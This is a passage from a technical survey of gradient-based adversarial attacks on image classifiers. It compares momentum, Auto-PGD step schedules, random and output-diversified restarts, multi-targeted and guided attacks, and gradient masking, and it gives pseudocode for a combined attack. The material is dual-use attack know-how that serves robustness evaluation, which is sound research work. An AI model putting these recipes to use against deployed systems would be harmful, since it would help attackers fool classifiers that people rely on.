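If that velocity would carry the search past a maximum, the gradient at the point it would reach already points back, so the correction comes one step earlier than with heavy-ball momentum. Li shows that, after a change of variables, the method is heavy-ball momentum with an extra term, μη(gₜ − gₜ₋₁). When the gradient is shrinking, this term shortens the step in advance. The difference between successive gradients provides information about curvature, but each step still requires computing only one gradient.

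*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin et al., 2021) describes the corresponding attack, which Jiadong Lin had earlier proposed with other colleagues. It computes the gradient at the look-ahead point xₜ + αμmₜ, then proceeds as in the momentum iterative method. If the attack divides each gradient by its 1-norm, the entries of mₜ are so small that, over ten steps on a 299 by 299 photograph, the look-ahead shifts the average pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of α. That could hardly affect the result, so the experiments presumably used a larger scaling, such as division by the mean absolute entry. The choice of scaling makes no difference to the original momentum method, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient.

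Wang, Lin and colleagues designed an attack that, at each step, averages the gradients at 11 points along the previous gradient direction and adds that average to the running sum. Each step therefore takes 11 gradient computations instead of one.

### Does momentum escape poor local maxima?

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum steadies the direction of the search and helps it escape from poor local maxima. The first claim is well supported, because they measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations (1 when two perturbations point the same way) and found it higher with momentum.

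Their evidence for the second claim is mostly about transfer. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and tested the resulting images on other networks. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later ran the same comparison on their own sample of images in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, as did Wang, Lin and colleagues on theirs. The table gives the share of the attacked images that also fooled Inception-v4.

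| Attack on Inception-v3 | Dong and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 28.2% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 22.8% | 27.5% | 20.3% |
| With momentum | 48.8% | 54.3% | 44.5% |
| With Nesterov's look-ahead | | | 51.9% |
| With averaged nearby gradients | | | 72.7% |

On Inception-v3 itself, every attack in the table except the single step succeeded on 100.0% of the images, so momentum roughly doubled transfer without changing the success rate on the network under attack. Three groups found that momentum improves transfer, but only 15% of the momentum examples fooled a version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several networks. The look-ahead brought no gain on such networks.

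Dong and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from momentum carrying the search past poor local maxima, where the basic iterative method easily gets trapped. They identify these maxima with small regions near an image where only one network makes a mistake. Such regions may exist because different networks learn similar but not identical decision boundaries.

However, an example can transfer poorly without being a poor maximum. A local maximum is poor if its loss is well below the highest loss in the allowed set. An example that fools only Inception-v3 may still have a very high loss on that model. Both methods had a 100% success rate, so success rates cannot show which one reached the higher loss.

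An attack that searches one network's loss more effectively can produce examples that transfer less well to other networks. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50 with several methods and tested the resulting examples on six other networks. AutoAttack, although one of the strongest standard tests of a network, transferred less well than the basic iterative method to all six. On Inception-v3, for example, the success rates were 13.9% for AutoAttack, 18.5% for the basic iterative method and 36.3% with momentum.

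Dong and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that steadier directions produce larger changes in the 2-norm, and larger changes may transfer better. Pixel B, for example, finished where it started without momentum but used its whole budget with momentum. Size cannot be the only reason, though. A single gradient step of length ε moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so its 2-norm is about as large as possible, yet it transferred at 28.2%, against 48.8% with momentum. Size could still account for part of the gain over the basic iterative method. Measuring how much would require comparing the two methods at equal 2-norm. Repeating the attack with a 2-norm budget and steps of ε/T does not ensure this, because those steps add up to ε only if they all point the same way.

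Networks that resist attack provide a better test of the escape claim, because success rates have room to rise. Croce and Hein ran PGD with and without momentum on 43 such networks, using 100 steps and five restarts each. Their momentum mixes a quarter of the previous move into each new one. The next table shows robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' two adversarially trained networks. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

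| Network and step size | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε/4 | 44.83% | 44.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 2ε | 46.46% | 44.99% |
| MNIST, ε/4 | 90.88% | 90.29% |
| MNIST, 2ε | 91.97% | 91.03% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, momentum made almost no difference with a moderate step and helped by 1.5 points with a very long one. Most other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the study followed the same pattern, which suggests that momentum mainly reduces overshooting on these networks. On MNIST, momentum helped slightly even with a step of ε/4, and Croce and Hein also found that PGD without momentum reached significantly lower losses. Either an escape from poor maxima or faster convergence could explain the MNIST results.

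Evidence from newer models is no more favourable to momentum. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered images to make models that read both images and text give a reply chosen by the attacker. When the question was the same as during the attack, PGD's success rates on three models were 0.69, 0.93 and 0.27, and the momentum method's were 0.68, 0.96 and 0.22. Momentum scored higher on one model and lower on two, and the differences were smaller than the standard deviations, so it brought no consistent gain on the model under attack.

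### The trouble with a fixed step

An attack needs a step size α with or without momentum. If α is too small, the search may run out of steps before it has crossed the allowed set, and if α is too large, the search cannot converge. Suppose the loss along one pixel peaks at a change of 0.013 and α is 0.01. The sign step takes the pixel from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.02, after which it alternates between those two values and never gets closer to the peak than 0.003. With α = 0.001 the pixel would reach the peak, but only after 13 steps.

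Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often cycles on robust images, but they saw this only at the edge of the allowed set. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, the search ended by alternating between two images, and the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. Since the entries of these vectors are +1 or −1, this means about 15% of the signs changed at every step.

Such cycles can take up most of a long run. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, stopping at the first repeated point saved about 90% of all steps on four of five ImageNet networks and 42% on the fifth, without changing the measured robustness. On two CIFAR-100 networks it saved less than 2%, because few runs repeated a point within the limit. Stopping at a repeated point does not work with momentum, since the search can return to the same image with a different accumulated sum and then move in a different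 direction.

Many evaluators use a step size of α = ε/4. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it for 20-step attacks and describes it as consistent with common practice. Croce and Hein compared fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. But the best step size varies between networks. Without momentum, increasing the step from ε/4 to 2ε lowered one network's robust accuracy from 66.8% to 57.3% and raised another's from 6.0% to 17.2%. An evaluator who tries only one step size could therefore miss many adversarial examples.

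### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of steps. The search begins with very long steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows.

The first step size is η = 2ε, the full width of the infinity-norm box. Wherever the search starts, a sign step of that length followed by projection takes each pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range. After this first move, each update has two parts:

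zₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(gₜ))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second adds three quarters of that step's displacement to a quarter of the previous displacement.

Auto-PGD's momentum changes how far a pixel moves, unlike Dong and colleagues' momentum. If a pixel has come to rest at +ε and its gradient then starts changing sign at every step, plain PGD with η = 2ε moves it from one edge to the other, a distance of 2ε each time. With the same η, Auto-PGD moves it to −0.5ε, then to +0.25ε, then back to −0.5ε. After the first move, Auto-PGD's moves are less than half as long as plain PGD's.

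Auto-PGD can halve η only at certain checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At a checkpoint, either of two conditions is enough to halve the step size:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
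2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first can miss. For example, a search could keep circling through the same five points, with the loss rising on four moves and falling on the fifth. It would pass the first test indefinitely because it raises the loss 80% of the time, but it would never reach a new point.

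After each halving, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far, so that the shorter steps explore the area around it. If the step size halves at all eight checkpoints, it falls from 2ε to ε/128.

The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run also explores for longer. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks. The runs at every fixed step size levelled off at lower losses. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss for every length of run from 25 to 1,000 steps. In longer runs, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. A higher loss is more direct evidence of a better search than any transfer rate, because the loss is what the attack is designed to maximise.

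### How much Auto-PGD gains

The broader comparison tested Auto-PGD on the 43 networks against six versions of PGD, which used the three step sizes with and without momentum. Every attack maximised the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and five restarts. On 32 networks, Auto-PGD did at least as well as the best of the six versions, with two exact ties. This standard is demanding because an evaluator would have to run all six to know which was best. Averaged over all the networks, robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the fixed setting that was most often the best of the six.

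Auto-PGD brings only a small gain on a typical adversarially trained network. It lowered the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 44.81% to 44.56%. Its main benefit is protection against a badly chosen step size. Under the 2-norm, even that benefit nearly disappears. Auto-PGD and the best fixed-step version differed by no more than 0.05 percentage points on any of the six networks tested.

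Auto-PGD was the weaker attack on the other 11 networks, by less than 0.1 points on five and by 2.2 to 6.8 points on six. On those six, the strongest version of PGD used a fixed step of 2ε and no momentum. Croce and Hein suggest that defences like these distort the loss so that its gradients are a poor guide, and that PGD with such long steps then works as a kind of informed random search. Auto-PGD shortens its steps and so loses that advantage. Momentum also weakened the 2ε attack on these networks, as one would expect if wide jumps helped.

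Some of these networks were much less robust than they appeared under any choice of step size. On one of them, robust accuracy was 57.3% under the best fixed step and 62.0% under Auto-PGD, but only 36.6% under AutoAttack, which also uses other losses and other kinds of search.

Doldo and colleagues conclude instead that PGD with a fixed step is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They tested both on seven CIFAR networks. Auto-PGD was weaker by 7 to 11 points on four of them, and the attacks differed by at most 1.3 points on the other three. Croce and Hein had also tested one of those four networks. Both papers report nearly the same robust accuracy for it under PGD with a step of ε/4 (62.0% and 61.9%). Under Auto-PGD, however, Doldo and colleagues report 69.4%, while Croce and Hein had found 61.5% with the same total number of steps. This gap suggests a problem with Doldo and colleagues'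 Auto-PGD runs, so their result is weak evidence against the method.

Their other criticism of the original comparison is fairer, since fixed-step runs that fell into a cycle did waste their remaining steps. Restarting from a new random point whenever a cycle appears uses those steps, but it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks. Auto-PGD is still in use, for example in the evaluation in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

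### Steps that shrink on a schedule

Auto-PGD shortens its steps based on the progress of the search, while other attacks shorten theirs on a schedule set in advance. Li decreases the step size along half a cosine wave, from a maximum to a minimum, then resets it to the maximum and continues from the image produced by the last cycle. The long steps at the start of each cycle are meant to move the search out of a local maximum.

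Yin and colleagues based their attack on Adam, a common optimiser for training networks. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that pixels with small gradients can still change quickly. Taking the sign of the result would undo this, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. The attack therefore scales the whole step to a chosen 2-norm. With their settings, the last of ten steps is about a third as long as the first. Transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 54.3% with ordinary momentum to 60.7%. The attack changes the scaling, the shape of the steps and their schedule at once, so the result does not show how much the shrinking steps contributed.

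More recently, Tao and colleagues ran the basic iterative method on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on Inception-v3. The transfer rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with 20. They attribute the fall to oscillation caused by the constant step size. A sign step divides each gradient entry by its absolute value, so a pixel's effective step size, α/|gᵢ|, grows near a maximum, when it should shrink.

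Their remedy prevents each pixel's step size from growing. It essentially divides the accumulated gradient by its largest past value for that pixel instead of its current value. A pixel whose accumulated gradient has dropped to a third of its peak then moves a third of a full step. For adversarial inputs made on ResNet-50, adding this rule to the momentum iterative method raised transfer to Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3% and to VGG-16 from 59.4% to 67.2%. But when they added the rule to a stronger attack, transfer to ViT-B, a different type of network, fell from 65.3% to 58.7%.

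Oscillation is a plausible cause of the falling transfer rate, but the experiments do not isolate it. The new attack's step constant was two to four times that of ordinary momentum, so longer steps may have produced some of the gain by pushing more pixels to the edge of the budget. A control with equally long steps and no decay would separate the effect of step length from that of decay. The fall from 37.1% to 15.5% could also come from smaller changes to the image, since with steps of ε/T every reversal leaves a pixel short of its limit. Or the search may have fitted ResNet-50 too closely, which is how Dong and colleagues explain a similar decline.

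The theory behind the remedy also differs from practice. Tao and colleagues prove that the gap to the best loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, but only if the loss is concave over the allowed set, with no separate peaks. They argue that the set is small enough to justify this assumption. But a small set does not guarantee that a network's loss is concave, and a concave loss would have no poor local maxima. The theorem also applies to the average of all the points on the path, whereas the attack returns the last one. Finally, it assumes that the step constant shrinks as 1/√t, but the experiments kept it fixed.

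*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* likewise replaces the sign with a separate scaling for each pixel. Adding this scaling to eight momentum attacks generally raised their transfer rates, so the benefit of keeping some information about gradient size is not specific to one attack.

Wang, Liu and colleagues report that, in attacks on the model itself, a fixed step size lowers their targeted loss steadily at first but later makes it fluctuate, so the attack alternates between success and failure. To stop this, they multiply the step size by a constant factor after every iteration. The alternation does no harm in an ordinary robustness test if the program keeps the first image that fools the network. It matters more in their setting, where one image has to keep working when users ask different questions about it.

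## Random starts, restarts and added noise

An attack that always starts at the original image and uses no randomness takes the same path every time, so rerunning it after a failure is pointless. A random starting point helps when the gradient at the original image is tiny or misleading. Repeated restarts help when a single run may climb to a poor local maximum. Random step sizes can break up the cycles that fixed steps sometimes fall into. Perturbed gradient descent adds noise to the input during the search to leave saddle points. Attacks on unseen networks add noise so that the result depends less on the one network whose gradients the attacker can compute.

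### Starting away from the original image

PGD's usual random start changes each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, then clips the pixels to their valid range.

The original image can be a bad place to compute a gradient, because the network is often very confident there. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, measured the squared length of the gradient at CIFAR-10 test images. On an undefended network, it averaged about 7,400 for misclassified images and 23.6 for correctly classified ones, and the smallest value was 3 × 10⁻³². A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, but when the entries are that small, rounding errors may decide their signs.

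A large gradient can also mislead an attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an Inception-v3 network trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary Inception-v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but a single step reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. The loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. Training had weakened the examples that the single-step attack produced without making the network resist strong ones.

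Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is to take a random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient at x′)

The random step size α is set to ε/2. A pixel moves by the full ε if the random step and the gradient step have the same sign, and returns to its original value if they don't, so about half the pixels end up unchanged. If the loss were linear, this would halve the expected increase in the loss. The table shows the share of ImageNet images misclassified with a budget of 16/256, using steps that aim at the class the network considers least likely.

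| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception-v3, single-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, single-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, one gradient computed after a random step caused more errors than two gradients computed without the random step. On the other three networks, the second gradient strengthened the attack more than the random step did, but the random step helped on all four.

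Random starts also changed adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their randomised attack, it classified over 90% of those examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. According to *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), later researchers drew the starting point from the full budget, which made single-step training competitive with PGD training, though only with certain step sizes and network designs. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) tested each kind of training on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Under 500-step PGD, accuracy was 0.0% after single-step training without a random start, 34.2% with the small random step, 46.0% with a start from the full budget, and 47.0% after PGD training. The network trained without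 a random start scored higher under the single-step attack (96.9%) than on unaltered images (92.9%), so that attack was clearly not finding the worst case.

### The arithmetic of restarts

The starting point can decide whether a run succeeds even when the gradient is accurate everywhere. Suppose a network gives a picture the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for truck, and that only one pixel matters. Changing that pixel by δ, which can range from −0.03 to 0.03, raises the dog logit by 20δ and lowers the truck logit by 60δ. A search that lowers the margin increases whichever wrong logit is higher. From the original image that is dog, so the search raises the pixel to the limit and stops with a dog logit of 1.6, still below the cat logit. Lowering the pixel by 0.03 would have raised the truck logit to 2.3 and changed the classification to truck. The truck logit exceeds the dog logit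 only when δ is below −0.00625, so a uniform random start leads to success with probability 0.40.

If one run succeeds with probability p, then R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^R. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R.

In the one-pixel example, at least one of five runs succeeds with probability 92%. With p = 0.01 and R = 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker would need about 300 runs to raise it to 95%.

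An evaluator can also use the formula to interpret failures. If 1,000 runs all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%, because a higher p would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But p could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, all 1,000 runs would fail 37% of the time. The bound applies only to this attack, since changing the loss or step size can change p.

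Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how much restarts can matter. They tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that add a penalty on the logits during training, on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. The first attack in the table uses common default settings, and the other two use steps about 20 times as long.

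| Training method | 40 steps, one run | 200 steps, one run | 200 steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two penalties produced a loss with many local maxima, which made most single runs of the attack fail but gave almost no real protection. On the adversarially trained network, 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy by less than five points and required two million gradient computations for each image that remained correctly classified.

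These results also show that p varies greatly between images. One run broke about 70% of the images that the network with clean logit pairing had classified correctly. If every image had had that same 70% chance, practically none would have survived even ten runs, yet 4.1% survived 10,000. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images, they found some images on which only a few starting points led to a high loss. (Mądry and colleagues went as far as 100,000 restarts, to compare the maxima that different runs reach.)

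### Why random pixels give similar searches

The restart formula requires p to be above zero, but p can be negligible when the change to each pixel is drawn at random. Suppose the effect in the cat example is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, so that the logits depend on the average change. A random start needs an average change below −0.00625 to reach the side where "truck" leads. The individual changes mostly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of only 0.0003, and the required value is 20 standard deviations away. Practically every restart will begin on the dog side and fail in the same way, although the starting images differ in nearly every pixel.

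Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore choose starting points that differ in their logits. Their method, output-diversified initialisation, draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. These numbers form a vector w, and the attack takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

x ← Π(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ(w · logits(x)))).

It then runs an ordinary attack from the resulting point. Two steps before the attack are usually enough, because each is as long as the budget. In the cat example, reversing the signs of w reverses the direction of the steps, so half of all choices of w lead to the truck side. The probability of success rises from almost zero to one half, and the probability that five restarts all fail is 1 in 32.

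On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 0.38 for uniform random starts and 6.41 for output-diversified starts. Taking two ordinary PGD steps from random starts raised this distance only to 0.43, so the much larger increase came from the random direction in logit space.

Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD for two fewer steps after an output-diversified start, to offset the two steps the start itself takes, so both methods used the same number of gradient computations. With 20 restarts, output-diversified starts lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network. On MNIST, it fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. They suggest that the MNIST network is closer to linear, so random pixel changes already produce more varied outputs. Output-diversified starts also helped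 Carlini and Wagner's minimum-change attack, reducing the average 2-norm of its perturbations on the ImageNet network from 1.58 to 1.32.

The most effective logit directions also follow patterns, which differ between networks. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, recorded which directions had led to adversarial examples on 11 defended networks. On some networks, these directions lowered the correct class's logit and raised the wrong one's, as expected. On others, they tended to raise the correct class's logit first, which Liu and colleagues attribute to gradient masking. Their attack uses random directions in its first run and favours the signs that worked in later runs. With 150 attack steps per image, the learned directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points on eight networks and by 0.8 to 2.5 on the other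 three. On one of those three, robust accuracy was 42.5% with random directions, 40.0% with learned ones and 55.5% with the learned ones reversed, so a bad start can cause an attack to miss many adversarial examples.

### Trying each class in turn

An attacker can also vary the search without relying on chance. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced the multi-targeted attack, which makes a separate run for each wrong class and maximises that class's logit minus the correct class's logit. In the cat example, the run aimed at "truck" succeeds from any starting point, although the run aimed at "dog" fails.

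Splitting the problem this way excludes no adversarial images, because an image is misclassified exactly when at least one wrong logit exceeds the correct one. It can also make each search easier. If the logits were linear over the allowed set, the difference between any two would be linear too, and PGD could not get stuck below its maximum. An untargeted search follows the highest of these differences, which can have several separate peaks even when each difference is linear. Searching for each wrong class separately takes more computation, since CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes and ImageNet has 999. Evaluators can limit this by trying only the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

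The multi-targeted attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, using 180,000 gradient computations per image. Tashiro and colleagues later reduced it to 44.00% with about 3,000, after tuning their settings for that network. On the MNIST network, the multi-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 88.36%. Gowal and colleagues reduced it slightly further, to 88.21%, with a tuned version of ordinary PGD that used the same amount of computation. Output-diversified starts reduced it to 88.13%.

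### The guided attack

Sriramanan and colleagues aim to get a similar benefit from a single run. Their guided attack maximises

max over j ≠ y of pⱼ(x̃) − p_y(x̃) + λ‖p(x̃) − p(x)‖₂²,

where p stands for the class probabilities, x is the original image and x̃ the altered one. The first two terms are the margin with its sign reversed, measured in probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities, whichever class gains. Its gradient is

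2λ Σⱼ (pⱼ(x̃) − pⱼ(x)) ∇pⱼ(x̃),

so the classes whose probabilities have already changed most get the most weight. Like momentum, this keeps the search moving in the direction it has taken so far. The weight λ falls steadily to zero during the run, and the last steps therefore maximise the margin terms alone. The run starts at a random corner of the budget, with every pixel at +ε or −ε. (The published pseudocode compares the probabilities with those at this corner instead of those at the original image. In that version the extra term has no effect on the first step, because the difference is still zero.)

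On ten CIFAR-10 networks, one guided run of 100 steps gave a robust accuracy 0.75 to 2.8 points lower than five 100-step runs of Auto-PGD with a margin-based loss, and it needed a fifth of the gradient computations. But the extra term does not account for all of this improvement, because Sriramanan and colleagues also found that measuring the margin in probabilities strengthens the attack by itself.

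The guided attack had no clear advantage over a multi-targeted attack aimed at the five most likely wrong classes. With 500 gradient computations each, the guided attack was stronger on four networks, the multi-targeted attack was stronger on five, and they tied on one. Their results never differed by more than 0.21 points. Combining the two attacks gave the lowest accuracy on all ten networks.

### Randomness during the run

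*WITCHcraft*, by Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), randomises the step size. At every step it multiplies each pixel's move by a separate random number, so step lengths range from 0 to 2a and average a. A search that would otherwise alternate between two points then almost never returns to exactly the same image.

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, random step sizes lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100. Chiang and colleagues write that the advantage grows with the number of steps, but here it shrank. Ten restarts of 20-step PGD reached 45.21%, using twice as many gradient computations as the 100-step runs. On this network, random steps mostly make a short search faster. On MNIST, the gain lasted in longer searches, with accuracy falling from 92.52% to 91.68% with 100 steps and from 91.91% to 91.00% with 500. Chiang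 and colleagues' explanation, that randomness helps the search leave local maxima, fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results.

Random changes to the input during the search mainly help adversarial examples transfer to other networks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) applies random transformations to the image as the basic iterative method runs. In one comparison, this raised the success rate on Inception-v3, which the attack had no access to, from 20.8% to 53.8%, and on an adversarially trained version from 4.6% to 11.1%. The success rate on the attacked network was already close to 100%.

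Changing the objective during a run can have an effect like a restart without starting the search over. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches from one loss to another partway through. Combining cross-entropy with one of two margin-based losses lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 or 1.39 points, compared with using a single loss.

### Gains at equal cost

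Liu and colleagues compared several ways of starting a search, using the same margin loss, the same shrinking step sizes, and five runs of 100 steps per image for each. The output-diversified runs also used ten initialisation steps each, which may have added up to 10% to their computation. The columns are four defended CIFAR-10 networks, named after their defences.

| Start or target | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
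|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 60.77% | 54.38% | 51.74% | 55.00% |
| Uniform random start | 60.65% | 54.29% | 51.50% | 52.98% |
| Multi-targeted, three classes | 60.51% | 54.08% | 51.59% | 50.92% |
| Output-diversified start | 59.74% | 53.49% | 51.13% | 38.56% |

On the first three networks, uniform random starts improved the attack by at most 0.24 points over starting at the original image, even with five attempts. Output-diversified starts gained a further 0.4 to 0.9 points. On Feature Scatter they gained more than 14 points and came close to AutoAttack's 36.6%. As with the logit penalties, a large gain from better starting points suggests that the defence had been blocking the search.

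Evaluators can also save computation by choosing which images to restart. Before each restart, Liu and colleagues rank the surviving images by loss and drop a growing share of those with the lowest loss, because the attack is least likely to succeed on them. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. Together with the learned starting directions, this gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 networks tested. The difference averaged only about 0.1 percentage points, but the attack needed roughly a tenth as many passes through the network.

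### A combined attack

The following pseudocode combines these methods with momentum, shrinking steps and projection. Here x is the original image, Π projects onto the allowed set around x, and L is the loss to maximise.

```
 1  best ← x
 2  repeat R times:
 3      z ← random point of the allowed set
 4      w ← one random number in [−1, 1] per class
 5      twice: z ← Π(z + ε · sign(∇(w · logits(z))))
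 6      m ← 0
 7      for t = 1 to T:
 8          g ← ∇L(z)
 9          m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁
10          z ← Π(z + α_t · sign(m))
11          if margin(z) < margin(best): best ← z
12          if margin(best) < 0: return best
13  return best
```

Line 3 moves the search away from the original image, where the gradient may be tiny or misleading. Lines 4 and 5 spread the starting points out in logit space; without them, the method is ordinary random restarts. Line 6 clears the accumulated gradients so that the last run's direction does not carry over into the new one.

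Lines 8 and 9 update the running sum as in the momentum iterative method. If the gradient is exactly zero, the program must skip the division. Line 10 takes a step whose length α_t shrinks during the run, then projects the result. The projection must always be centred on the original image. In Li's published pseudocode, each new cycle uses the previous output as its original image, so the total change could exceed the budget after a few cycles. Li's update also subtracts the sign of the gradient, which would lower the loss that the attack is meant to raise.

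Line 11 keeps the best point found in any run, because a later step can overshoot it. It compares margins because the loss is only a surrogate. The comparison adds almost no computation, since the next gradient computation needs the logits at z anyway. Line 12 stops at the first success. With R = 5 and T = 100, an image that survives every run takes 510 gradient computations, including the ten for initialisation. If no run succeeds, line 13 returns the point that came closest to fooling the network, and its margin helps the evaluator decide whether to try more restarts.

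## Loss functions and gradients that vanish or mislead

Momentum, shrinking steps and restarts all depend on a usable gradient. The gradient is usable at a local maximum, since it correctly shows that no small permitted move raises the loss. But a search can also stall where the loss could easily rise, because the computed gradient is zero or points the wrong way. Restarting may not help then, and the search needs a different loss or a different way of computing the gradient.

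Researchers call a model's tendency to cause this second kind of failure gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack that doesn't rely on the faulty gradient can find them. (Even an accurate gradient can mislead an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount.)

### How confidence erases the cross-entropy gradient

If zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability, the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

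L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Raising z_y changes the first term at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of p_y. Raising a wrong logit zᵢ changes only the second term, at a rate of pᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Since 1 − p_y is the total probability of those classes, this equals

∇L = Σ pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y).

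Each term in the gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong logit relative to the correct one, and is weighted by the probability of that wrong class. As p_y, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1, all the weights approach zero, and so does the gradient, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels.

In exact arithmetic, the size of the gradient would not matter to a sign step. But most networks run in single precision, which cannot store a number between 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. Suppose a network gives an image the logits (30, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. A second network is identical except that it divides all its logits by 10.

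| | Logits (30, 0, 0) | Logits (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 1 − 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.909 |
| The same in single precision | 1 | 0.909 |
| Weight on ∇z_y, exact | −1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | −0.091 |
| Weight on ∇z_y in single precision | 0 | −0.091 |
| Weight on each wrong logit's gradient | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.045 |

The two networks always give the same answer, but only the second has a reliable gradient. In the first, the weight on the correct logit has become exactly zero because single precision cannot store tiny differences from 1. The weights on the wrong logits stay nonzero because it can store tiny numbers. If raising a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 5 and both wrong logits at a rate of 1, the exact gradient is −7.5 × 10⁻¹³, so the attack should lower the pixel. But the computed gradient is +1.9 × 10⁻¹³, so the sign step raises it.

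When a wrong class's logit is about 87 below the correct class's, its probability is about 10⁻³⁸, and single precision loses accuracy below that value. At a gap of about 104, the probability is zero under any rounding. Every entry of the gradient and its sign are then zero, so the search does not move.

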